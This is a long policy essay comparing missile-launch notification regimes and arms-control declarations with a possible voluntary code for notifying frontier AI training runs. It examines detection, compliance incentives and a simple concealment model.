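| Duty to file | Political promise | Political promise; members dispute whether filing is optional | Legal duty for states with relevant activities |
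| Filing | More than two thirds a few years after 2005; no current public figure | 113 states in 2024, about 60% of members | 83 states for 2024, perhaps 91% of those with something to declare |
| Checks | No verification body, but other states can detect launches | No verification body, and states can hide the activity | OPCW staff query gaps and inspect sites |
| False or incomplete declaration | The US declaration for 2007 left out all launches | Soviet returns concealed a weapons programme | Syria's 2013 declaration left out chemicals and sites |

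### Which record is the better guide to AI

At first sight, AI training resembles biological research more than missile launches, because outsiders cannot easily check what is declared. Neighbours that had tracked eight missile launches would know that a declaration of three was false. Outsiders cannot count laboratory work in the same way, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to conceal. A foreign government would not normally have its own count of a rival's training runs to compare with a declaration either.

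In biology, as in AI, the same equipment can also serve different purposes. The biological treaty bans relevant materials and technology unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose, as CBW Events explains in its February 2026 reports. It does not rely on a list of forbidden equipment, so an inspector who finds a fermentation tank still has to work out whether its owner is making a vaccine or a weapon. It is similarly hard to tell whether a data centre is being used for training or everyday use.

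Frontier AI is harder to hide than work on dangerous microbes, because a frontier developer needs a huge data centre, while a small team can grow a microbe in an ordinary laboratory. The Soviet case makes this difference less reassuring. Biopreparat was enormous, and Western intelligence agencies had suspected some Soviet sites since the 1970s, but they could not establish what people did inside the buildings they could see. Outsiders could likewise identify large data centres and ask about them, but seeing the buildings would not show whether the answers were true.

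A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the Soviet government was hiding something it had promised never to do, so an honest declaration would have admitted a violation. A voluntary code on AI notice would cover lawful work that developers often advertise themselves, so they would have much less to lose by declaring it honestly. In this respect a training run resembles a space launch or a phosgene plant more than a secret weapons laboratory. Developers would still have reasons to withhold information, since knowing the size and timing of a run could help a competitor, and a military project might be entirely secret. But these are mostly reasons to leave things out, as the United States did in its declaration for 2007, and weaker reasons to tell a false story that officials must keep up for years.

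The low filing rate for biological returns is also a poor guide to filing under an AI code. Many of the treaty's members are small states with few officials, whereas an AI code would depend on a handful of governments and rich companies that could easily handle the paperwork. The filing rate among states with active missile or space programmes would be more relevant, but the Hague Code's members do not publish it.

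Chemical declarations are the closest in form to notices of AI training runs. Private companies report lawful activity above a set quantity, much as AI developers might report training above a compute threshold, and governments pass the information to the OPCW. But the OPCW's high filing rate is partly due to a legal duty to declare and staff who notice missing declarations. A voluntary AI code modelled on the Hague Code would have neither.

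The biological record is therefore the better guide to whether outsiders would catch a false AI declaration, and it suggests that they might need a defector to do so. It is less useful for predicting how often anyone would file a false declaration, at least while large training runs remain legal. The Soviet returns would be a much closer precedent if governments agreed to cap training compute or ban some kinds of training, because a developer that had broken the rule could then file an honest declaration only by admitting the violation.

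## Which states gave notice, which stopped and which stayed out

Outsiders know slightly more about launch notices than about yearly declarations, mainly because officials have talked to reporters and a few documents have leaked. Most of what outsiders know is about the United States and Russia.

### American silence and Russia's suspension

The United States joined the Code in 2002 and filed its yearly declarations, but sent no launch notices through the Code for more than seven years. It did so while it waited for a planned notification system with Russia and a joint centre where the two countries would share warning data.

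Russia began sending notices in 2004, and for four years the United States received them without sending any. This mattered little to American safety, because the two countries were already notifying each other of long-range missile launches under their 1988 agreement. France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had also sent notices, according to two anonymous foreign officials cited in *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

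Russia stopped giving launch notices on 1 January 2008. It made no public announcement, and the news came out only because several foreign officials confirmed it to the association's journal. The suspension was to last at least a year. It applied only to launch notices, and officials expected Russia to keep filing its yearly declaration.

These officials said Russia had given two main reasons. The first was that other members had rejected its proposal to make the notices and declarations more optional, a change that Russia thought would attract countries outside the Code. China had asked for something similar during the negotiations. The second was that some members were not sending notices, a complaint obviously aimed at the United States.

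Russia's reasons are hard to reconcile, since it wanted notices to be more optional but also objected that others already treated them that way. Perhaps it would have accepted either a looser rule for everyone or American compliance with the existing one. The Code may also have given Russia an easy way to show displeasure. Russia was quarrelling with the United States over planned missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, and a month earlier it had suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. When Russia proposed two new arms control treaties that February, Canada's disarmament ambassador, Marius Grinius, replied that existing measures like the Code were "regrettably falling into disuse".

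The United States changed its policy in May 2010, a month after it signed the New START treaty on nuclear arsenals with Russia. The United States promised the other members, in a confidential note described by The Moscow Times, notice of its commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of its intercontinental and submarine-launched missile launches, without explaining which missile launches it would leave out. Alberque and colleagues write that the first notices followed in June and that Washington hoped Russia would reciprocate. A senior diplomat expected Russia to do so.

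| Period | United States, through the Code | Russia, through the Code | Both, under the 1988 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | No notices | No notices | Notices |
| 2004–2007 | No notices | Notices | Notices |
| 2008 to mid-2010 | No notices | Suspended | Notices |
| Since mid-2010 | Promised for most long-range missile launches and for civilian space launches | Probably resumed, date unknown | Notices, so far as outsiders can tell |

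The public record almost stops after 2010. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique writes that both countries have been meeting their obligations under the Code, but gives no figures. Alberque and colleagues call compliance over the Code's lifetime "spotty" and think it is impossible to assess either country's current record from open sources.

Their caution seems right. An outsider could list many launches, because space launches are public and the US Air Force announces its Minuteman missile tests. To work out what share of its launches a state had given notice of, the outsider would also need the notices, which members keep confidential. Even with both, the outsider could not tell whether the United States had kept its 2010 promise, because it did not specify which launches were exempt.

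Governments are better able to tell whether the notices have continued, because American officials receive Russia's notices and can detect Russian launches. There seem to have been no public accusations since 2010 that either country had stopped. That is modest evidence that both have kept notifying, because the press reported Russia's first suspension within weeks.

One large participant can easily weaken a voluntary promise, as the United States did. Its failure to give notice hardly affected anyone's safety, but it gave Russia a reason it could defend publicly for stopping its own notices. An AI code would be vulnerable in the same way if the leading developer, or the government of the country with most of the leading developers, joined and then withheld its notices.

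### Why the 1988 agreement lasted

While Russia was withholding notices from the Code's members, it kept sending them to Washington under a 1988 agreement. Alberque and colleagues found no reported interruption since that agreement took effect, and it has now outlasted a much larger treaty.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections, data exchanges and many kinds of notification. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. In late March Russia stopped all notifications under the treaty but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, the Arms Control Association reported. The Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, would not say whether those notices would cover every test that New START had covered, according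 to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). That June the United States stopped sending some of the treaty's data. Ryabkov told the Russian news agency TASS that both countries would keep sending launch notices because they helped avoid dangerous escalation.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States tested a Minuteman III in early March. B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether Washington had given notice, Ryabkov answered that the 1988 agreement "is working". CGTN (2025) reported that the Kremlin had also confirmed an American notice before a test the previous November. These confirmations are fairly good evidence, because a Russian official has little reason to credit Washington with a notice it did not send.

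*Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* (Aris, 2026) reports that by late May Russia had suspended talks with the United States on strategic stability and nuclear arms control. But in August the Russian foreign ministry still described its launch notices to the United States as a current, reciprocal practice.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The 1988 agreement has two parties, a narrow subject and a strong mutual interest, so its survival alone cannot show which of these matters most, but comparing it with other agreements helps.

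If Washington stopped sending notices under a two-party agreement, Moscow could stop too, and no other country would lose anything. When Russia retaliated through the Code, it cut off every other member, including those that had been sending notices themselves. But two-party agreements can also fail. The notification system that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 2000 never started. *Mitigating Miscalculation* cites interviews with officials in New Delhi and Islamabad, who said that India and Pakistan have each complained that the other failed to announce launches.

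New START is the best evidence for keeping an agreement narrow. It covered the same two countries and the same kinds of missile as the 1988 agreement on launch notices, but tied the notices to warhead limits and inspections. Russia could abandon New START and keep giving notice only because the 1988 agreement was separate. Governments also have less to argue about in a narrow agreement. The system planned in 2000 would have covered more rockets and involved sharing live warning data, and it ran into disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax.

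The strongest sign that mutual interest matters is Russia's behaviour in 2008, when it suspended notices to the Code's members but kept notifying the United States under their 1988 agreement. Narrow scope cannot explain that choice, because notices under the 1988 agreement contain more information than those under the Code. Notifying the United States protected Russia from an American mistake that could have led to a nuclear strike. Most of the Code's other members could not have made such a mistake, so Russia lost little by not notifying them. India and Pakistan have at least as much reason to fear a misunderstanding, but they have not always given notice as agreed, so mutual interest does not guarantee compliance.

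Legal force probably matters less. The 1988 agreement is legally binding, unlike the Code, but so was New START.

On this evidence, the United States and Russia still want launch notices because each has an interest in the other's, and the notices survived the collapse of other arms control between them because their scope is narrow. The effect of the number of parties is harder to judge, because there is no agreement among many countries with an equally strong interest in one another's notices. If governments want notice of AI training to continue when relations are bad, they should probably keep it separate from any treaty that limits training.

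### States outside the Code

Alberque and colleagues list Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria, as well as China, North Korea and Pakistan, as important states that have not joined. The Middle East has the lowest share of members. Brockmann reports in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* that every European state was a member in August 2023, but only three of the 15 Middle Eastern states were. Qatar has since joined.

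The number of members doesn't show how much missile activity the Code misses. According to a US Defense Department report that Alberque and colleagues cite, China, which is outside the Code, tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined. An AI code could have the same problem if dozens of governments joined but one of the few countries with frontier developers stayed out.

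China is willing to give notice to some countries. It signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009 that covers missiles and space rockets, and the two countries renewed it in 2020. A general preference for secrecy is therefore not enough to explain why China has refused to make a similar agreement with the United States.

Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for China's reluctance to notify the United States of its missile tests. American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch, and regular notices would draw attention to how often China tests. Chinese officials also worry that the United States would take more risks near China's coast if a clash became less likely to escalate. China does not normally fire test missiles eastward over the Pacific, and American tests there do not threaten Chinese territory, so both countries have less to gain from notices than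 Washington and Moscow did in 1988.

These explanations are mostly inferences about Chinese motives, but the geographical one fits the record well. China reached an agreement with Russia, a nuclear-armed neighbour, and has avoided one with a country across an ocean. But friendlier relations with Russia could also explain this, and China has no such arrangement with India, another nuclear-armed neighbour. China could receive Indian notices by joining the Code, which India joined in 2016, but it has declined.

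North Korea has an obvious reason to stay out. The UN Security Council has forbidden it to launch ballistic missiles, so it would be announcing a violation each time it gave notice. It tested another new type of ballistic missile on 3 October 2026, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique.

Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, so giving a yearly outline of its policy on the missiles that could carry them would be awkward. Egypt, Syria and Iran may see little reason to be more open than Israel. Iran stayed out and also voted against a 2022 UN resolution supporting the Code. It relies heavily on ballistic missiles because its air force is weak, and the Code covers those missiles but not the aircraft and cruise missiles of Iran's rivals.

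Pakistan already receives notice of many Indian missile tests under the 2005 agreement. Joining the Code would also bring it notices of Indian space launches, but it would have to share its own notices and an outline of its missile policy with well over a hundred governments. Critics of the 1987 export controls saw them as an exclusive arrangement that protected Western technology. The Code is open to every country partly to answer this criticism, but a reluctant government can still object that the Code originated in the same group.

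### China's Pacific tests and the joint statement

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres across the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It reportedly gave notice to the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it, although China had reportedly told France. Alberque and colleagues call the notice a hopeful sign and suggest that China gave it because the test was so unusual and its neighbours were likely to object.

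China's next Pacific test, a submarine launch in July 2026, led to no progress toward a formal agreement. The missile came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice, but still expressed concern about a nuclear-capable missile landing in their region.

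On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating forum in Geneva. In a joint statement, they asked for 24 hours' notice and called on countries to take part in notification arrangements, naming the Code as an example. They also promised to hold to account any state that fell short of its responsibilities, and criticised recent tests in the Pacific without naming China. All 41 governments belong to the Code, as do Russia and India, which did not sign the statement.

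The Chinese disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had not joined the Code and was not bound by it. Li called the July notice a goodwill gesture that others should not exploit for political ends, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). He also accused the United States of failing to meet its own responsibilities on notices. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the 41 governments of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

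Li was right that the Code does not bind China. The charge of double standards also has some basis, since the United States joined the Code in 2002 but sent no notices through it until 2010. However, that does not make a few hours' notice adequate.

Li also argued, less convincingly, that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers. That figure matches China's tests over the open Pacific in 1980, 2024 and 2026, but seems to leave out its many tests over its own territory.

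The dispute also shows a risk in giving notice voluntarily. The United States welcomed China's notice in 2024 and criticised a shorter one two years later. A government that expects each voluntary notice to become the new minimum may give fewer. AI developers could respond the same way if they gave early notice of one model and were then criticised for doing less with the next.

Russia also rejected the statement. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), its foreign ministry called the demands legally unfounded and said they were not addressed to Russia. The ministry defended Russia's record by pointing to its existing exchange of launch notices with the United States, although Russia also belongs to the Code.

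### Cruise missiles and gliders

The Code's drafters expected members to add to its transparency measures over time, but members have not done so. Its most obvious gap is cruise missiles, which can also carry nuclear warheads. The United States refused to include them during the drafting. Germany and others later proposed extending the Code, and several states argued again for including cruise missiles at the 2022 annual meeting, which reached no agreement. Brockmann found no sign of progress in 2023.

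The Code does not cover cruise missiles, and more states now have them. Brockmann and Héau report that three states had cruise missiles when the Code began and at least 25 had them in 2022. One such missile is Russia's Burevestnik, which has a nuclear engine and intercontinental range. Shulha, in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*, cites analysts who counted at least 13 Burevestnik tests between 2017 and 2019, all without notice. Neither the Code nor the 1988 agreement required notice of these tests.

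Hypersonic gliders are harder to classify. A rocket lifts and accelerates the glider as it would a ballistic warhead, but the glider then separates and steers through the upper atmosphere. The Code has no firm definition, so a state could reasonably treat the launch as a ballistic missile launch or as something new. Notice would also be less useful than usual, since the glider may turn away from the announced heading. In May 2026 the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique held a workshop on how these weapons might fit into arms control, alongside the annual meeting.

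Extending the code is difficult because it requires consensus, and it has become harder as more states have acquired weapons they would have to announce. The drafters might have found it easier to include cruise missiles in 2002, when only three states had them. AI developers may likewise find new ways to make models more capable without doing anything that meets a code's original definition of a training run. Members would then have to agree on a wider definition after some had started to benefit from the gap.

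### Whether the Code changed behaviour

The Code's first aim was restraint, but Brockmann and Héau find its effect on the spread of missiles hard to discern. They count at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, down from 34 in 2002. Many states were retiring old Soviet-era missiles, which they might have done without the Code. Over the same years, a small group of states with large programmes expanded them, and the number of missile types in service rose significantly. Nobody seems to have identified a missile programme that a government gave up because of the Code.

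The evidence that the Code has led states to give more notice is stronger. In EEAS's *Conference on Disarmament*, the European Union calls the Code an important confidence-building measure because it provides standard launch notices to all members. The clearest example is the United States, which decided in 2010 to give notice under the Code. It had already been notifying Moscow for 22 years, and the Code gave it a way and a reason to inform more than a hundred other governments. It is hard to see why Washington would have started doing so without the Code. The change still took more than seven years and left out some missile tests.

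Defenders also value the Code as a standing forum. Members meet annually, and some have opened their space centres to foreign visitors. France received observers at its launch site in French Guiana in December 2022, including some from countries outside the Code, and diplomats visited the Hokkaido Spaceport in Japan in September 2026. Such visits help officials from different countries get to know one another, but they reveal much less about missiles because the hosts choose the site and have shown civilian ones.

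Meetings under the Code have also gone badly. In 2022 delegates walked out during arguments over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the meeting ended on the first of its two planned days because they could not agree whether the public statement should mention the war. In 2023 they again failed to agree on a statement, and at least one state, probably Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair. Alberque and colleagues observe that the public statements had become less detailed, which they take as a sign that negotiations were making no progress.

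Support elsewhere is broad but is no longer growing much. UN General Assembly resolutions backing the Code received 161 votes in favour in 2004, 176 in 2020 and 167 in 2022, when fewer states took part. The Central African Republic became the first member of the Code to vote against such a resolution. Only São Tomé and Príncipe and Qatar have joined the Code since February 2020.

Even so, members kept exchanging notices through the worst of these quarrels. Brockmann and Héau report that the exchange kept working in 2022, including for missile tests, and Brockmann found the same in 2023. A state can send a notice without anyone else's consent, so officials could continue while their diplomats argued over a single page of text.

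## Why launch detection makes notices believable

Members of the Code can check a launch notice, rather than take it on trust, if they or a friendly government can watch the launch. Unannounced launches are visible too. This is passive observation, which means learning about an activity without the help of whoever carries it out. A government planning a launch knows that others will probably see it, and takes this into account when deciding whether to give notice.

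### Satellites, radars and telescopes

A rocket's exhaust is hot enough to stand out in infrared against the ground below. The American warning satellites (SBIRS) detect missiles of all ranges within tens of seconds of ignition, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea* (2023). China's satellites reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds, and an alert reportedly reaches a command centre in three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

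After a few minutes the engines burn out and the satellites lose the bright plume. Radars then take over, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *JEWEL*. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to find the missile's position. From several positions, a computer can work out the missile's path and project roughly where the warhead will land, because a coasting warhead moves almost entirely under gravity.

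Radar's main weakness is that the curve of the Earth hides distant objects unless they are high enough. By simple geometry, a radar at sea level has a clear line of sight to an object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away. That distance falls to about 1,100 kilometres for an object at 100 kilometres, and to about 25 kilometres for a cruise missile flying at 50 metres. Intercontinental missiles climb very high, so distant radars can follow them for much of their flight.

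Space launches are even easier to detect, because they leave objects in orbit. The US military tracks nearly 50,000 human-made objects there (Clark, 2025, *The military's squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert*). Its equipment includes nine telescopes at three sites around the world and a radar on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, that can follow an object the size of a beach ball more than 36,000 kilometres away (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). Russia also tracks objects in orbit, using its warning radars and telescopes in Tajikistan that can see objects up to 40,000 kilometres high, according to the reference page *Early warning*.

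A government that launched a satellite in secret would have to explain a new object passing over other countries for months or years. It may also have a legal duty to register the satellite. Under a 1974 UN convention, member states report the date and place of each launch into orbit, usually in a yearly list. Alberque and colleagues note that China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are all members. A long-range test missile, by contrast, flies for about half an hour and leaves nothing in orbit, so somebody has to be watching at the time to detect it.

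### Warnings to aircraft and ships

A state that fires a missile into the open ocean usually has to warn the public beforehand, because aircraft and ships might be in the way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, requires states to co-ordinate activities that could endanger civil aircraft. A paper for ICAO's assembly of member states describes missile launches without advance notice as inconsistent with the 1944 convention that established the agency.

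ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Space Object Launch and Re-entry Activities Coordination* (2026) sets out how this should work. It covers ballistic launches and makes the state responsible even when its military conducts the launch.

The launching state's air traffic authority should contact its counterparts at least ten days ahead, and ideally 14. It sends them the likely time and the coordinates of the airspace at risk, including a safety margin. Those authorities should publish a warning to pilots at least seven days ahead. The two sides then settle the final dates no later than 24 hours before the window opens.

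The requirements for warning pilots are stricter on timing and place than the Hague Code's. The Code sets no deadline and requests only a direction, whereas a pilot needs to know the corners of the danger area. Anyone can read the warnings, so an analyst can draw a likely flight path between a danger area near a launch site and another far out at sea. Even when a warning does not name the hazard, the shape and position of the areas often make it easy to guess.

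These rules help to explain why a state gives up so little by giving notice under the Code. A state that warns pilots to avoid a stretch of the Pacific has already disclosed the approximate time and place of the launch, so a notice through the Code adds mainly the class of rocket. Alberque and colleagues point out that China regularly issues such warnings for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and space rockets, and they regard this as effectively giving launch notice. Chinese officials also sat on the group that drafted the Asia-Pacific guidance.

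The rules have less effect on tests over a country's own territory, where its government can close the airspace without telling foreign airlines why. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, China tested its intercontinental missiles almost entirely inside its borders from 1980 until its Pacific launch in 2024. The aviation agency, ICAO, also cannot force anyone to comply. In October 2017 its governing council condemned North Korea for repeatedly firing ballistic missiles over or near international air routes without notice, but the country has kept testing missiles.

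### Who can see which launches

The United States, Russia and China all have infrared warning satellites. In early 2026 analysts disagreed about how many of Russia's still worked. Most appeared, from their orbits, to have stopped making routine corrections, but a planned move to new positions could also explain the change. Russia relies less on satellites than the United States does and has a large radar network.

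Other countries can detect much less on their own. Europe still depends on American warning data, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces. In October 2025 France and Germany agreed to launch one or two warning satellites each, and they plan to have a first working system in the early 2030s. Japan and South Korea rely mostly on radars on land and at sea.

The Carnegie Endowment's account of North Korean launches shows the limits of those radars. In February 2023 South Korea reported two missiles, while Japan at first reported at least three and then corrected its count to two. Two months earlier, Japan had counted one missile and South Korea two. In April 2022 North Korea tested two missiles that stayed low and flew only about 110 kilometres. Neither South Korea nor Japan reported the test at the time, and American authorities in Guam were the first to disclose it publicly.

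Some of these gaps may have been in reporting rather than detection, since a government can detect a launch and choose not to disclose it. But two well-equipped countries were watching a neighbour they expected to fire missiles, and they still struggled with cruise missiles and with missiles that flew low or only short distances.

Notice under the Code is also weakest for short-range and cruise missiles. This doesn't prove that states promise notice only where others could catch them. Short-range missiles cause less alarm in distant countries, and the United States refused to include cruise missiles while its satellites could detect many launches that its allies missed.

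### States that cannot check anything

Most of the Code's 145 members, including Ghana and Uruguay, have no warning satellites or long-range radar, so they could not themselves detect a missile that Russia fired without notice. One might therefore object that detection cannot be what makes the Code believable to them.

A few governments with sensors can tell many others about missile launches. American launch data already goes automatically to allies through shared warning systems, a US service member told The Jerusalem Post. South Korea, Japan and the United States began sharing data on North Korean missiles in real time in December 2023, according to AFP's *S. Korea, US, Japan begin sharing real-time data on N. Korean missiles* (2023). The American unit responsible for missile warning tracked thousands of launches in the two years to July 2025. The unit's commanding general said that allies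 and US forces abroad often get no other warning, according to Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (2025).

A country can also have a reason to give notice when only some members can detect its launches. If Russia expects the United States to detect an unannounced launch and complain, Russia has a reason to announce it, and Ghana benefits without owning a radar. The governments that can detect launches are also, on the whole, the ones whose misreading of a launch would be most dangerous.

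This answer works only if the governments that see a launch are willing to talk about it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US government disclosed relatively little about North Korea's launches in 2022, while it regularly released figures on Russia's missile use in Ukraine. A government might also ignore a friendly country's failure to give notice, or keep quiet to avoid revealing how well its sensors work. Members outside the American alliances have to rely on public statements by governments they may not trust.

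Negotiators have twice come close to sharing launch data more evenly. Russia's 1999 proposal included an international centre that would detect launches and report them to all members. In 2000, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a joint centre where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have exchanged data on their two countries' launches, and later on those of other countries. Neither centre opened, so the Code's members depend on a few national warning systems built for other purposes.

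### When secrecy is worth the risk

A simple model shows how the chance of detection affects the decision to give notice. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for missiles or for AI.

Let p be the probability that others detect an unannounced event, v the value of keeping it secret, and L the loss if they discover the concealment. A sender that keeps quiet gains v with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average, silence is worth

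(1 − p)v − pL

If giving notice brings neither a gain nor a cost, the sender does at least as well by giving it when this amount is zero or less. That happens when

p ≥ v / (v + L)

| Value of secrecy | Detection probability at which notice pays |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the loss (v = L/10) | 0.09 |
| Equal to the loss (v = L) | 0.50 |
| Ten times the loss (v = 10L) | 0.91 |

For an intercontinental missile, the probability of detection, p, is close to 1, so even a mild penalty can be enough to make a state give notice. At p = 0.95, giving notice is the better choice unless secrecy is worth more than 19 times the penalty. At p = 0.1, the penalty would have to be at least nine times the value of secrecy, and a diplomatic complaint is unlikely to be that severe.

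Detection gives a state no reason to announce its launches if nobody objects to its silence. When L is zero, p must reach 1, so a state gains by keeping quiet whenever it has any chance of going undetected. The United States lost little by withholding its notices from the Code until 2010, although Russia could see its launches. North Korea's launches are visible too, but announcing one would spare it very little criticism, because the UN forbids them anyway.

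The model leaves out any direct benefit from giving notice. If notice is worth b to the sender, giving it is worthwhile once p reaches (v − b)/(v + L), and when b is at least as large as v, it is worthwhile even if nobody is watching. For long-range missiles, b is probably large for Washington and Moscow, since each wants to avoid alarming the other. This could explain much of why their 1988 agreement has lasted, so the survival of launch notices does not prove that detection was responsible.

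Other simplifying assumptions matter too. One is that the sender knows p and compares average gains with average losses. Another is that discovery destroys all the value of secrecy, although in practice a rival may learn of an event too late to respond. Observers are also assumed to be able to tell whether notice was due, which is doubtful where a code defines its subject loosely, and any notice given is assumed to be true.

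The model also treats each decision as a single encounter, while states in the Code deal with one another for decades. A sender caught concealing a launch may face an immediate complaint and also lose future notices from others. Suppose that secrecy is worth 10 and the immediate loss is 1, so the required detection probability p is 0.91. Now add a continuing exchange of notices worth 1 a year, which would end if others discovered the concealment. If the sender values each year at 90% of the one before, the future exchange is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9. The total loss rises to 10, and the required detection probability falls to 0.5.

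If the sender instead expects relations to collapse soon and discounts each year by half, the future exchange is worth only 1 and the required probability is 0.83. The prospect of future dealings therefore restrains governments least when they expect a breakdown.

Hiding many events is also harder than hiding one. If others have an independent 20% chance of detecting each unannounced event, a sender that hides ten has only an 11% chance of escaping detection every time.

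### Talk that costs nothing and claims that others can check

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studies a similar problem, in which employers cannot tell which applicants are able. A degree can help employers identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to obtain and weaker applicants decide it isn't worth the effort. A launch notice mostly lacks this protection against imitation, because a state planning an attack can fill in the same form as a state planning a test.

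*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses messages that nobody can check and that the sender loses nothing by sending. It finds that such messages can carry information when the two sides want roughly the same outcome, but become vaguer as their interests diverge.

In the standard example from "Strategic Information Transmission", the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to act as though it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing. Rival states share an interest in avoiding accidental war, so a statement that a launch is only a test can be informative even though nobody can verify the intention. A general assurance of "restraint" is less informative, because every government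 would like its rivals to believe it.

The results are different when a sender can keep quiet but cannot get away with a lie. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed why silence may then be hard to sustain. If ten sellers have goods with qualities from 1 to 10 and all stay silent, buyers assume an average of 5.5, so sellers with qualities of 6 and above prove theirs. Buyers now assume an average of 3 for the rest, so the sellers with 4 and 5 come forward. This continues until only the worst seller, who has nothing to gain by speaking, is still silent.

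Launch detection lets others check the time, launch area, direction and usually the class of rocket given in a notice. They must still take on trust the flight's purpose and most of what a state writes about its missile policy in its annual declaration.

Ronald Dye explained an important exception in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Silence is less damaging when the audience cannot tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. If quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all senders don't know their own quality, a version of Dye's model predicts that those who do know stay silent when their quality is below about 0.41. Even if 90% know, those below about 0.24 stay silent.

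Once observers have detected a missile launch, the state responsible cannot claim that it had nothing to announce. A developer that has given no notice of a training run might still be able to make that claim.

### Six predictions for a voluntary AI code

Under an AI code, p would probably be lower for a training run than it is for a long-range missile. The missile record and the incentives above suggest how such a code would work in practice.

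1. Developers will announce what others would soon learn anyway. In the last weeks before a model goes on sale, secrecy about its existence is worth little, so a release notice costs almost nothing. A training notice may give up months of secrecy, and outsiders might never hear of a run whose product a developer abandons or keeps for internal use. The American promise of 2010 fits this pattern, since its exceptions were for missiles and not for civilian space launches. A good test would be to take the large runs that become public later and see how many of them the developers had announced in advance.

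2. Those with least to declare will join most readily. Secrecy about launches is worth nothing to a state like Andorra that makes none. Some states with large programmes joined the Hague Code too, including the United States, Russia and India, so the prediction is about who hesitates. A long list of AI signatories would mean little until someone counted how many of them train frontier models.

3. Silence by a leading party will lead others to stop. Russia cited missing notices from other members when it suspended its own in 2008. This is the least secure of the six, because it depends heavily on one case in which Russia had other grievances, and nobody seems to have reported that France, Japan or Norway followed. Frontier developers compete more directly than most members of the Code, however, and one that gives notice while its main rival does not would be handing over information for nothing.

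4. Simple forms will raise the number of filings more than they improve the content. The Hague Code's short form for states with nothing to report probably attracted more filers, but it did not make anyone's declaration more detailed. An AI code with a one-page form could likewise report excellent participation while learning very little about anyone's training runs.

5. The code's scope will lag behind the technology. Members of the Hague Code have never agreed to add cruise missiles, and each state that acquired them gained a reason to resist. An AI code that defined its subject by a compute threshold would face the same resistance once developers had found ways to improve models with less computing in any single run. A rule that updated the definition automatically, without a new consensus, would give this prediction its best chance of being wrong.

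6. Confidential filing will prevent the public from judging who complies. Even the basic facts can remain in dispute. Alberque and colleagues list Japan among the countries that reportedly received notice of China's Pacific missile test in 2024, while the U.S. Department of Defense maintains that China did not notify Japan. An outsider cannot settle the matter without seeing the messages. AI developers would have better commercial grounds for confidentiality than most missile forces do, so researchers and voters would probably have to rely on governments' word, or on leaks, to find out which developers had given notice.

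## What outsiders can see of an AI training run

A developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, along with the buildings, cooling and electricity to run them. Outsiders can observe much of this infrastructure, but they can learn little from it about what the chips are computing. To know whether a developer had withheld a training notice, a government would have to learn that a run had taken place, who was responsible and roughly how large it was.

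### Buildings and cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In early November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, came first with an estimated 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

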